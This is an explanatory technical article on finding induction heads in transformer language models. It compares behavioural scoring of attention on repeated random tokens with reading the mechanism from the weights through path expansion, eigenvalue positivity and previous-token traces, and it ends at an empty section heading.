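# Finding induction heads: reading the weights compared with scoring attention on repeated random tokens

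## What an induction head is and the two ways of finding one

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that continues a repeated pattern. If the text so far contains some item A followed by B, and A appears again, the head raises the probability the model assigns to B as the next item. This works for any A and B, unlike a stored table of common word pairs. The name comes from inductive reasoning, because B followed A once and so may follow it again. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reported induction heads in very small models, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) looked for them in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

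Researchers care about induction heads mainly because of in-context learning, a model's tendency to predict better the more of a text it has already processed. Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may account for most of it, based on causal evidence in small models and mostly correlational evidence in large ones. Testing such a claim requires knowing which heads are induction heads. Researchers can identify them by reading the model's weights to look for the mechanism, or by running the model on repeated random tokens and scoring each head's attention.

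### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. The tokenizer in Olsson and colleagues' models splits "The Dursleys" into "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". At every position the model computes a number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Raising one logit relative to the others makes that token more likely.

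Each position carries a running vector, the residual stream, between the incoming tokens and the outgoing logits. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that vocabulary entry. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output back. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so one layer can leave information in some directions of the vector for another layer to pick up. The vector has plenty of room for this, since the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained have 768 numbers per position and a single head typically reads and writes only 64 or 128 dimensions.

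Attention heads move information between positions. (The other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each position by itself.) Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$. The attention score from position $i$ back to position $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$. A softmax over all positions up to $i$ turns these scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to 1. The head then adds to position $i$

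$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j ,$$

where $W_O$ is a fourth matrix that maps the result back into the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues treat an attention head as two separable parts. The QK circuit consists of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which affect only the attention weights $A_{ij}$, and it determines where the head attends. The OV circuit consists of $W_V$ and $W_O$, which affect only what the head writes given those weights. To justify the split, they imagine running the model once, saving every attention pattern, and running it again with those patterns held fixed. In an attention-only model, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens (leaving aside normalisation), so one can study the OV circuit with ordinary matrix algebra.

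### One repetition, step by step

After the token sequence "Mr", "D", "urs", "ley", "was", "Mr", "D", a good guess for the next token is "urs", because "urs" followed "D" earlier. Two attention heads in different layers together produce this guess.

The first is a previous-token head. At every position it attends to the position just before and writes that token's identity into the current residual stream. After it has run, each position holds its own token and also a record of its predecessor:

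| Position | Token | Record of the preceding token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr | none |
| 2 | D | Mr |
| 3 | urs | D |
| 4 | ley | urs |
| 5 | was | ley |
| 6 | Mr | was |
| 7 | D | Mr |

The induction head sits in a later layer. Its query at position 7 encodes the current token, "D". Its keys encode the third column of the table, not the second. Only position 3 has "D" in that column, so it gets the high score. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0. The softmax then gives position 3 a weight of $e^5/(e^5+6)$, or about 0.96. The OV circuit reads the token at position 3, "urs", and raises its logit.

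If "urs" does come next, the process repeats at the next token. The query is now "urs", position 4 has "urs" in its record, and the head promotes "ley". Because of this repetition, induction heads can reproduce whole passages and not just pairs of tokens.

The head attends to the token after the earlier "D", not to the "D" itself, because the record of "D" is at the later position. The identity of that token, "urs", doesn't affect the attention score but almost entirely determines the output.

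When the current token has not occurred before, the head has nothing to match, and in the models of Elhage and colleagues it attends to a special token at the start of the text and contributes almost nothing. When the token has occurred before but a different one follows it this time, the head raises the probability of the wrong token. Olsson and colleagues give an example from the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then, for the first time, before "Potter". At the stage of training when induction heads form, the model gets worse at predicting "Potter" there, because it has begun to give more probability to the "D" of "Dursley".

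### Why one layer is not enough

A single head in a standard transformer could not do all this. The score it gives to position 3 depends on what the residual stream holds at positions 7 and 3. In the first layer, position 3 holds only the token "urs" and perhaps some information about its place in the sequence. Nothing there indicates that "D" came before, so the head would give "urs" the same score if it had followed "Mr" or a comma. An earlier head has to copy the identity of the preceding token to position 3 before a later head can match on it.

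One-layer models have a cruder substitute. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models devote much of their capacity to copying. Such a head attends to an earlier token that could plausibly come next, based on statistics from the training data, and raises that token's logit. For example, when the current token is "R", one such head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph". On ordinary text this can look a lot like induction, but the head relies on having learned in training that "alph" tends to follow "R". It can't use what followed "R" earlier in the text.

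An induction head needs keys that contain information about the previous token, which usually takes a second layer. Olsson and colleagues showed that the second layer isn't essential by changing the architecture so that each head could mix the key at position $j$ with the key at position $j-1$, in a proportion that the model learns. With this "smeared key", a one-layer model showed the same abrupt gain in in-context learning that ordinary models show only with two or more layers.

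### Three ways for heads to combine

Two heads compose when the later one uses what the earlier one wrote. In *Induction*, Demidov and Goswami (2024) sort composition into three types by which of the later head's matrices reads the earlier head's output. In K-composition, $W_K$ reads it, so the earlier head changes the later head's keys. In Q-composition, $W_Q$ reads it, which changes the queries. In V-composition, $W_V$ reads it, which changes what the later head passes on.

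The circuit in the table uses K-composition, since the record of the preceding token enters through the later head's keys. Q-composition also changes where the later head attends, but does so by adding information to the query beyond the current token. Some induction heads use it to match on more than one preceding token. It also allows a different mechanism, which is covered below in the discussion of GPT-2.

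V-composition does not change the later head's attention pattern. It chains two movements of information into one, so the pair behaves like an extra head with its own attention pattern and OV circuit. For instance, two previous-token heads in a row would move information about a token two places forward. Elhage and colleagues removed all such chains at once from their two-layer model and found only a small effect on the loss. Finding induction heads is therefore mostly a matter of looking for K-composition, though Q-composition complicates the search.

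### From a cluster of findings to a definition

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues started from the weights of a two-layer, attention-only model, measuring how strongly each second-layer head reads from what each first-layer head writes. Several second-layer heads showed strong K-composition with one first-layer head, which attended mostly to the previous token. (A software bug distorted the original diagram. The corrected one keeps this result and shows that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.) Attention patterns on a paragraph of Harry Potter then suggested that the second-layer heads often attended to earlier instances of the next token.

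A single familiar paragraph is weak evidence, so the researchers fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowledge of English doesn't help on such input, but the heads still attended to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

Elhage and colleagues then returned to the weights with an eigenvalue test. Roughly, a positive eigenvalue means that the matrix maps some combination of tokens to a positive multiple of itself. In the OV circuit, this suggests copying. In the part of the QK circuit that runs through the previous-token head, it suggests matching a token with an earlier copy of itself. All the induction heads in the model had strongly positive eigenvalues in both. The test might be circular, since strong K-composition had drawn attention to these heads in the first place. Elhage and colleagues reply that composition can be strong without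 being positive, and that they did not select heads for positive OV circuits either. That seems right, although the result comes from only one small model.

None of this defined an induction head. The same group acknowledged this less than three months later in the 2022 paper, writing that they had found "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms" that tended to occur together and had named the heads in that cluster. The loose usage is harmless while everything in the cluster occurs together, but it matters when someone wants to count induction heads in a model where only some of the cluster is visible.

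Olsson and colleagues were in that position. They wanted to follow induction heads through the training of 34 models, the largest with 40 layers. Most of these models have MLP layers, and an MLP applies a nonlinear function to its input, so one cannot simply multiply matrices from one head through to the next as in an attention-only model. Something that a previous-token head writes may reach the later head directly, or partly by way of neurons that nobody has interpreted. They judged the analysis of weights and eigenvalues to be "much more complicated" in such models, and defined the induction head by what it does. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, it must show two properties:

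- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Using random tokens rules out the one-layer trick with "Ralph". A random sequence has no plausible continuations for a head to attend to, but a head that uses the earlier occurrence can still find the right token. The definition has no sharp cutoff, because real heads show both properties to varying degrees. Olsson and colleagues describe a continuum with a clear group of heads well above chance.

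"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines the heads by behaviour, then checks in small attention-only models whether they use the mechanism described in earlier work. It reports that the behavioural scores in these models correlate well with the matching measures from the weights, for both attention and copying. This is good support for using the behavioural test as a stand-in for the mechanism in that kind of model. Extending the inference to large models with MLPs is an extrapolation, and the researchers say they could not reverse engineer induction heads there.

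### What hangs on the choice

A behavioural label describes what a head does on one kind of input, while a weight label is a claim about how the head does it. One label can be true of a head when the other is false.

Testing behaviour is practical because researchers can run the test on any model whose activations they can access, at every stage of training, without a theory of what the layers in between are doing. Tom Lieberum, an outside researcher, applied the criterion to the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found likely induction heads in both. Testing behaviour also makes sense in principle if the question is which heads help a model exploit repetition, because a head that does so belongs on the list whatever its internals look like.

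The argument for reading the weights is that testing a head on some inputs doesn't show how it will behave on others. Repeated random tokens make a clean test because they are so unlike ordinary text, but this also makes them unrepresentative. Someone who can identify the matching and copying steps in the parameters can work out what the head will do without running it. Olsson and colleagues compare this to a programmer recognising an algorithm in source code. Attention patterns alone also reveal only half of the circuit. They show where the induction head attends, but not that it depends on a previous-token head to get there.

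Recent work suggests that the behavioural label can cover quite a varied group of heads. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, describe induction heads by their attention to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one, and study them in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the current token has had several different successors, the heads differ in which successors they attend to, and this varies with context. A test that repeats one random sequence will tend to miss these differences, because every earlier copy of a token then has the same successor. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, from Northeastern University, also distinguishes heads that copy token by token from those that copy by meaning.

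The weight label, by contrast, can be too narrow. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 work by Q-composition. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head then attends one position after it, without using any record of the preceding token. Despite this unusual mechanism, such a head meets the 2022 definition of an induction head, but it fails a weight test that checks only for K-composition with a previous-token head.

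## Scoring heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens

The behavioural test scores each attention head by its average attention to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This average is the prefix-matching score, which some researchers call the induction score. Researchers build the input, so they know in advance where an induction head should attend.

### Computing the score

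The basic procedure is short:

1. Draw $N$ tokens at random from the model's vocabulary.
2. Append an exact copy, which gives a sequence of $2N$ tokens.
3. Run the model on the sequence and save every head's attention weights.
4. For each position $t$ in the second copy, read off the weight on position $t-N+1$.
5. Average these weights, then repeat with new random sequences and average again.

The token at position $t$ also sits at position $t-N$ in the first copy, so the token that followed it there is at $t-N+1$. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define the score in this way. With $k$ for a token's place within its copy, and $A_{i,j}$ as before for the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, the score is

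$$I=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}A_{N+k,\,k+1}.$$

The sum omits the last token because its target would be position $N+1$, which belongs to the second copy.

In this example, $N=4$ and p, q, r and s are four unrelated tokens. The table shows three rows of one head's attention matrix, with made-up numbers and the targets in bold.

| Current position | 1: p | 2: q | 3: r | 4: s | 5: p | 6: q | 7: r |
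|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: p | 0.10 | **0.80** | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | | |
| 6: q | 0.20 | 0.05 | **0.65** | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | |
| 7: r | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.50** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The token at position 5 is p. Earlier, q followed p at position 2, so the target is position 2. The target moves one step to the right with each row of the attention plot, so an induction head appears as a diagonal stripe. The score is $(0.80+0.65+0.50)/3=0.65$.

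A perfect induction head would score 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over all positions so far would score about 0.014 with $N=50$ and about 0.0007 with $N=1{,}000$, so a small score can still be far above chance.

A single run of the model gives scores for all its heads, so Olsson and colleagues could score heads throughout training, at 200 checkpoints for each of twelve small models and 14 or 15 for each of six larger ones. They removed heads one at a time only in the small models, because that takes many more runs.

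### Why the tokens are random

Random tokens exclude heads that rely on word statistics learned in training, such as the one that completes "Ralph". Those statistics are as likely to favour some other token in the sequence as the target, so over many random sequences they give the target no advantage. Only a head that uses the repetition can score consistently above chance.

Any one random draw can still put related words side by side. Bajaj and colleagues ran into this problem in a companion experiment on next-word probabilities, where a model might give "sky" a high probability after "blue" because of its meaning. They averaged over 5,000 orderings of the same 500 words. Researchers measuring attention scores have used far fewer sequences. Olsson and colleagues averaged over ten, and Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context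 Learning*, over five. Each sequence contains dozens of positions to average over, so this is probably enough to find the strongest heads, but a head near a cut-off could score above it on one set of sequences and below it on another.

The loss on repeated random tokens also provides a check on the whole model. For tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, no predictor can get its average loss on the first copy below $\ln 50{,}000$, or about 10.8. On the second copy, a model with good induction heads can get close to zero. If the loss does not fall there, the model is not using the repetition and is unlikely to have strong induction heads.

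Randomising the tokens leaves one alternative explanation for a high score. With a fixed $N$, the target is always $N-1$ positions back, so a head that attended 49 positions back regardless of content would get a perfect score at $N=50$. Running the test at several values of $N$ rules this out with little extra compute.

The score also does not measure how many preceding tokens a head matches. Olsson and colleagues report that the simplest induction heads match one preceding token but that many make a fuzzy match over several. Both kinds can score well because, in the second copy, the last several tokens also appeared together in the first. Their scores should differ only in the first few positions of the second copy, where the longer match is still incomplete.

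### Scoring what the head writes

The prefix-matching score doesn't measure what a head does with the token it attends to. Under the 2022 definition, an induction head must also raise that token's logit, which Olsson and colleagues measure with a separate copying score.

Another test feeds the model 25 random tokens, this time without repeating them. It multiplies what the head adds to the residual stream by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. This gives the head's direct effect on each logit, which leaves out anything that later layers do with its output. The test then subtracts the mean, since adding the same constant to every logit has no effect on the probabilities, and replaces negative values with zero. Finally, it compares the rise in the attended token's logit with the rise for all tokens in the sample.

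Olsson and colleagues describe this comparison as a ratio that runs from 0 to 0.5, which they rescale to run from −1 to 1. They give no formula, but a plain share of the total would run from 0 to 1. The stated range fits a ratio that counts the attended token twice:

$$r=\frac{c}{c+T},\qquad \text{copying score}=4r-1,$$

where $c$ is the rise for the attended token and $T$ is the total rise for all tokens in the sample, including the attended one.

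Suppose a head attends to "urs" in a sample of four tokens. Once the mean is subtracted, its effects are +3 on "urs", +0.5 on "ley", −1.5 on "D" and −2 on "Mr". Replacing the negative values with zero gives $c=3$ and $T=3.5$, so $r=3/6.5\approx0.46$ and the copying score is about 0.85. Without that replacement, the four effects would add up to zero, so $T$ would not measure how much the head raises the logits.

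On this reading, a copying score of 0 means that the attended token gets a third of the total rise, which is well above chance. A head that raised all 25 tokens equally would score about −0.85, so a head with a mildly negative score may still favour the token it attends to.

A more serious weakness is that the 25 tokens do not repeat. An induction head therefore has nothing to match, and the score reflects what the head writes when it attends to its default positions. The definition concerns copying on repeated sequences, and one could compute the same ratio on those.

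Crosbie and Shutova leave out the copying score. Following a study of the model OPT-66B by Bansal and colleagues, they argue that high prefix-matching scores are specific to induction heads, whereas less relevant heads also tend to copy well. Copying may well be a poor filter by itself, since most heads in one-layer models copy too, but that doesn't make prefix matching sufficient. A head could attend to B and lower B's logit, and its prefix-matching score would be just as high.

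Dropping the copying score probably does little harm to a list of the top few per cent of heads, and more to a longer list. In Olsson and colleagues' models, heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, and the association was stronger among the highest scorers. Crosbie and Shutova say explicitly that they use prefix matching as a proxy, and that identifying a true induction head requires mechanistic verification.

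### What the published versions do differently

Researchers use different tests to decide which heads to call "induction heads". Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) use a fourth test in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* to study whether induction heads are among the components that matter most for tasks such as translation and question answering.

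| | Random tokens | Copies | Tokens drawn from | How they select heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 | 4 | vocabulary without the most and least common tokens | no sharp cut-off |
| Crosbie and Shutova | 50 | 4 | vocabulary without the 4% most and least common tokens | top 1% or 3% of heads |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 | 2 | commonly used tokens | highest scores first, up to 300 heads |
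| Li and colleagues | 50 | 2 | token numbers from 100 upwards | elbow rule with limits at 0.1 and 0.3 |

A larger $N$ makes the test harder. The target is further away, so a head that favours nearby tokens does worse, and even an ideal head loses some attention weight to the extra positions. Drawing each token independently also produces accidental repeats in long sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.02 among 50 tokens but about 10 among 1,000. A token that occurs twice in the first copy has two successors, and attention to the wrong one counts as a miss. Drawing without replacement avoids these repeats.

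With more than two copies, the score depends on how attention is averaged. In the fourth copy, each token has three earlier occurrences, all followed by the same token, and a good induction head may divide its attention among these three successors. Both Olsson and colleagues and Crosbie and Shutova describe the score as an average over attention to these earlier successors. If every pair of positions counts as a separate entry in that average, even a perfect head can't exceed 0.5 with four copies, because each token in the repeated sequence has $1+2+3=6$ such pairs across copies two, three and four, but only three rows of attention, each summing to 1. Adding up the successors within each row before averaging restores the maximum of 1. Crosbie and Shutova report scores as high as 0.98, so their code presumably does this or counts only one successor per row. Comparing scores between papers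 requires knowing which method each paper used.

Filtering the vocabulary removes tokens on which a head may behave unusually. Very rare tokens appear so seldom in training that a model may represent them poorly, which makes them hard to match. Very common ones, such as commas, may attract or repel attention for reasons unrelated to induction. Li and colleagues remove only the first 100 token IDs, to avoid special and reserved tokens, and so keep the rare ones. Bajaj and colleagues use only common tokens, and acknowledge that they do not know whether other sets of tokens would give different results.

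Olsson and colleagues put a start-of-sequence token before the repeated tokens. Without it, they say, some heads that match prefixes on real text would get "anomalously low scores", probably because these heads attend to the start token when they find no match and behave oddly when it is missing. They left the token out of the copying test by mistake and say they should have included it. Adding a start token shifts both copies by one position, so the distance to the target is still $N-1$, but the range of rows in the average must also move by one.

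### Scores in real models and where to draw the line

In Crosbie and Shutova's results for Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, about 3% of the heads, or roughly 30 of 1,024, score 0.3 or more. These heads appear in many layers, and the strongest reach 0.98.

Induction heads appear at different depths in different models, so one has to score every head. Olsson and colleagues found them in the last layer of their attention-only models, and mostly in the second-to-last layer of small models with five or six layers and MLPs. In their 24-layer and 40-layer models, most were in the first half of the layers, but Lieberum found candidates in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo mostly from the middle layers onward.

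The averages that Bajaj and colleagues report are hard to reconcile with these results. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B, they give a mean score of 0.34 over all heads, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. If 97% of heads score below 0.3 and none of the rest exceeds 0.98, the mean cannot be above about 0.32, and it could come near that only if almost every head scored just under 0.3. A longer sequence should, if anything, lower scores. A mean of 0.34 would mean that a typical head puts a third of its attention on one position out of more than a thousand. An extra rescaling step would explain the numbers. It need not change the order of the heads, which matters for the rest of their study because they remove heads in order of score.

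Deciding which heads count as induction heads requires a cut-off, and the choice matters more in large models, where Olsson and colleagues found the distribution of scores less sharp than in small ones. Crosbie and Shutova take the top 1% or 3% of heads for their experiments, which makes it easy to compare the effect of removing these heads with that of removing the same number of random ones. But a rule based on rank always selects some heads, even in a one-layer model that has no induction heads. A fixed threshold can avoid this, but its meaning depends on the set-up. A score of 0.1 is about seven times what uniform attention would give with two copies of 50 tokens, and more than 140 times with two copies of 1,000.

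Li and colleagues let the data choose the cut-off within limits. They sort the heads from highest to lowest score, plot score against rank, and draw a straight line between the first and last points. The elbow is the rank at which the curve is furthest from that line, and they search for it among the top 20% of heads. With $K_{0.1}$ and $K_{0.3}$ for the numbers of heads that score above 0.1 and 0.3, they keep the top

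$$K=\max\bigl(\min(K_{\text{elbow}},\,K_{0.1}),\,K_{0.3}\bigr)$$

heads. Every head above 0.3 is also above 0.1, so the formula amounts to this: follow the elbow, but never drop a head that scores above 0.3 and never admit one that scores below 0.1. If 10 heads score above 0.3 and 25 above 0.1, an elbow at rank 18 keeps 18 heads, an elbow at rank 8 keeps 10, and an elbow at rank 28 keeps 25.

This rule is lenient in small models, labelling 24 to 26 heads in versions of GPT-2 Small, about a sixth of the total. It may also be unstable. It finds 49 to 61 induction heads in five of six fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, but only 15 in the sixth, which Li and colleagues trained on a question-answering dataset. Fine-tuning may have weakened the heads in that version, or the elbow may have landed elsewhere on a similar curve. The count alone can't show which happened, so it is better to publish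 the full list of scores with any count.

### Aiming at the wrong position

The most damaging mistake, and the easiest to make, is to read the attention at position $t-N$ instead of $t-N+1$. In the sequence [A][B]...[A], the target is B, but a natural description of the head is that it "attends back to the earlier A", and code written from that description uses the wrong position. The head in the worked example, which scores 0.65 on the correct diagonal, would then score $(0.10+0.05+0.05)/3$, or about 0.07. Heads that only detect that a token has occurred before would rank highest instead.

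The wording in the 2022 paper could cause a different error. Its recipe averages the attention from each token to "the tokens that preceded the same token in earlier repeats". Read literally, that is the token before the earlier A, at position $t-N-1$. Olsson and colleagues introduced this phrase in a correction in September 2022. Until then, they had described the targets as tokens "preceded by the current token", which was right, since A precedes B. The revised definition still describes the head as attending to the token that induction would predict next, which can only be B. The scores also agree well with a weight measure that tests for a match with the preceding token, which would be surprising if the code had the wrong target. The mistake is almost certainly only in the text, but anyone who reimplements the test from the recipe alone could copy it.

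A simple safeguard is to average the attention at each of several neighbouring offsets and see which average is highest. The offset favoured in a model's output can also vary. When Bajaj and colleagues ended a random list with a repeat of one of its words, the base version of Mistral-7B gave the highest probability to that same word, while the instruction-tuned version favoured the word that had followed it earlier in the list.

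### Attention that rests on the first token

When an induction head has nothing to match, it attends to the first token, which adds almost nothing to its output. This is correct behaviour in the first copy, so the score excludes those rows. Some heads also keep part of their attention on the first token in the second copy, and their scores then understate how much of their output comes from the target.

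One remedy is to weight attention by how much the head writes from each position. Using the matrices introduced earlier, the value-weighted attention from $i$ to $j$ is

$$\tilde A_{i,j}=\frac{A_{i,j}\,\lVert W_OW_Vx_j\rVert}{\sum_k A_{i,k}\,\lVert W_OW_Vx_k\rVert},$$

where the bars denote the length of a vector. Suppose that a head puts 0.60 of its attention on the start token, 0.30 on the target and 0.10 elsewhere, and that the vector it would write has length 0.05 for the start token and 1 for everything else. The products are 0.03, 0.30 and 0.10, and the target's share of their sum is about 0.70. By raw attention the head looks like a weak candidate, although most of what it writes comes from the right place.

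Value-weighting can also inflate a head's score. If the start token contributed nothing, a head with 99% of its attention there and 1% on the target would get a perfect score while hardly affecting the model, so the raw score is worth reporting too. Value-weighting also accounts for the length of a vector but not its direction, so it cannot replace a test of copying.

Anthropic's HeadVis work of 2026 computes the same quantity on ordinary text, treating the token after each earlier occurrence of the current token as a target. This tests heads on the kind of input that models actually process, but it reintroduces the learned word statistics that random tokens exclude. A word like "the" may also have dozens of earlier successors in a long document, so the score of a head that selects the most relevant one depends on whether the test counts one successor or all of them.

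## Finding the matching step in the weights

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends on one kind of input. To predict this from the weights, one can write the attention score as a function of the tokens and isolate the part that compares the current token with the token before the attended position. In an attention-only model, that part is a single matrix with a row and a column for every vocabulary entry. In an ideal induction head, the diagonal entries, which score each token against itself, are large and the rest are close to zero.

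### Expanding the attention score

Take a head in the second layer of an attention-only model. Its score from position $i$ to position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$, where $W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K$ and $x$ is the residual stream after the first layer. (Models usually divide this by a constant, which the algebra can ignore.) At each position, the residual stream is the token's own embedding plus whatever the first-layer heads wrote there:

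$$x_j = W_E t_j+\sum_h\sum_k A^h_{jk}\,W^h_{OV}W_E\,t_k .$$

Here $t_j$ is the one-hot vector for the token at position $j$, $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $W^h_{OV}=W^h_OW^h_V$, and $h$ runs over the first-layer heads.

Substituting this sum for both $x_i$ and $x_j$ and multiplying out gives a separate term for each pair of routes from the tokens to the score. Elhage and colleagues call this a path expansion. With 12 heads in the first layer, there are 13 routes on each side and so 169 terms:

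| Query side | Key side | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| plain embedding | plain embedding | 1 |
| plain embedding | output of a first-layer head | 12 |
| output of a first-layer head | plain embedding | 12 |
| output of a first-layer head | output of a first-layer head | 144 |

The term that matters for basic induction has the plain embedding on the query side and a previous-token head on the key side. For that head, $A_{j,j-1}$ is close to 1 and the other attention weights are close to 0, so the sum over $k$ reduces to the single token $t_{j-1}$. The term is then

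$$t_i^\top\,W\,t_{j-1},\qquad W=W_E^\top\,W_{QK}\,W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\,W_E .$$

From right to left, the product embeds the preceding token, passes it through the previous-token head's OV circuit, and compares the result with the embedding of the current token in the later head's QK circuit. The entry of $W$ in row $a$ and column $b$ is added to the score when the current token is $a$ and the token before the attended position is $b$. The attended token $t_j$ does not appear in the term. In the Dursley example, the entry in the row and column for "D" raises the attention from the second "D" to "urs".

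Elhage and colleagues write the same term as $\text{Id}\otimes A^{h_{-1}}\otimes W$. Here $\text{Id}$ leaves the query-side information where it is, $A^{h_{-1}}$ moves the key-side information forward by one position, and $W$ describes how the head compares the two.

Some of the 144 terms with heads on both sides can make the induction head match more than one token. Suppose a previous-token head supplies the query with the token at $i-1$, and a first-layer head that attends two positions back supplies the key with the token at $j-2$. A matching matrix between them makes the induction head attend more to places where the last two tokens both recur. Elhage and colleagues found that some two-layer models develop a head that attends slightly further back than the previous token, presumably for this purpose. A test of $W$ alone will miss this part of the induction head's score.

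Layer normalisation complicates the real computation by rescaling the residual stream whenever a layer reads from it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of it into the neighbouring weights. The remaining part multiplies each path by a positive number that varies with position, so it can change the size of a term but not its sign. It also makes terms that pass through different layers hard to compare, which matters when adding up contributions from many layers.

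### Why positive eigenvalues mean "same token"

The diagonal of $W$ holds the scores for exact matches. Its sum, the trace, equals the sum of the eigenvalues. The trace divided by the vocabulary size is the average amount this term adds to the score when the current token and the preceding token are the same.

The individual eigenvalues also describe matches between groups of tokens. If $v$ is a real eigenvector of $W$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $Wv=\lambda v$ and therefore

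$$v^\top W v=\lambda\lVert v\rVert^2 .$$

$v$ can be thought of as a weighted mix of tokens, for example with positive weights on plural nouns and negative weights on singular ones. When the same mix appears on both the query side and the key side, a positive $\lambda$ raises the score and a negative $\lambda$ lowers it. A head with many positive eigenvalues gives higher scores when the query and key agree along many directions at once, which Olsson and colleagues call "same-matching". Eigenvalue positivity, $\sum\lambda_i/\sum|\lambda_i|$, measures the balance between positive and negative eigenvalues. It is 1 if every non-zero eigenvalue is positive and about 0 for a random matrix, where positive and negative ones tend to cancel.

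With a vocabulary of 50,000, $W$ has 2.5 billion entries, but nobody needs to write it out. Everything in the product passes through the later head's queries and keys, which have perhaps 64 dimensions, so $W$ has at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues. Two matrix products $AB$ and $BA$ always have the same non-zero eigenvalues, which means that one can get them from the 64-by-64 matrix

$$M=W_K\,W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\,W_E\,W_E^\top\,W_Q^\top .$$

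Elhage and colleagues recommend this kind of reordering because it turns a slow computation on a GPU into an almost instant one on a CPU.

Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of matching but not proof. A matrix in which every entry is 1 has one positive eigenvalue and no negative ones, so its positivity is 1. Yet it adds the same amount to every score, and the softmax ignores a constant added to all scores from one position. Subtracting each row's mean before taking the trace removes this problem. A less obvious failure is possible with just two tokens:

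$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&-2.5\\1.5&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues, 1.5 and 0.5, are both positive, but each row has its larger entry in the first column, so the head scores the position after token 1 higher whether the current token is 1 or 2. This can happen because the eigenvectors need not be at right angles. Elhage and colleagues warn about such cases when they use eigenvalues to detect copying, and the same algebra applies here. A more direct check is to sample some tokens and count how often the diagonal entry is the largest in its row. This check compares scores only within a row, as the softmax does, whereas the trace adds up entries from different rows.

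### The previous-token trace

The matrix $W$ depends on a particular previous-token head, and a model may have several heads that fit the description to different degrees. Olsson and colleagues therefore combine all the earlier heads. To score a candidate head, they take four steps:

1. For every head in an earlier layer, measure how closely it resembles a previous-token head, by averaging its attention from each token to the one just before over an example text.
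2. Compute $W$ for the candidate with each of these earlier heads in turn.
3. Add up the matrices, weighting each by the average attention from step 1.
4. Take the trace of the sum.

The trace of a sum is the sum of the traces, so the result is

$$\tau=\sum_k p_k\,\operatorname{tr}\!\left(W_E^\top W_{QK}W^{k}_{OV}W_E\right),$$

where $p_k$ is the average from step 1 for earlier head $k$. A large positive $\tau$ means that the candidate tends to attend where the preceding token equals the current one. Heads in the first layer have no score, because there are no earlier heads for them to read from.

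The trace can't be computed from the parameters alone, because step 1 requires running the model. The candidate's contribution comes entirely from its weights, but the choice of partners depends on how the earlier heads behave on the text used. A head that attends to the previous token in prose but somewhere else in computer code would get a different $p_k$ from each. This probably matters little for the strongest previous-token heads, whose behaviour depends mostly on position.

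Previous-token heads are sometimes visible in the weights too. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer with one head per layer to find an item's label in a list of item–label pairs. This model adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream. Multiplying the first head's query and key weights by these position vectors gives a table of attention scores between positions. The largest entries lie one step off the diagonal, which means that each position attends to the one before it. Computing the table requires no example text. Heads in larger models are harder to read this way because they may combine position with content.

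In deep models, the weighting in step 1 can let many ordinary heads outweigh a previous-token head. In Olsson and colleagues' 40-layer model, with 40 heads per layer, a head in layer 21 has 800 earlier heads. If each puts 5% of its attention on the previous token, their combined weight is 40, compared with 1 for a perfect previous-token head. Their traces may be small or cancel out, but this isn't guaranteed. These terms also pass through different layers, so normalisation may scale them differently. Counting only heads with a high $p_k$ would reduce the noise but add another arbitrary cut-off.

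Unlike eigenvalue positivity, the trace depends on the overall size of the weights. Olsson and colleagues saw this when they plotted the trace over training. In their small models, it bends at about 5 billion tokens, where the training schedule reduced weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. They regard the bend as unrelated to the formation of induction heads because it comes after the heads have formed. Because of this dependence on weight size, raw traces are not directly comparable between models, or between distant checkpoints of one model.

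### Perfect weights with weak attention

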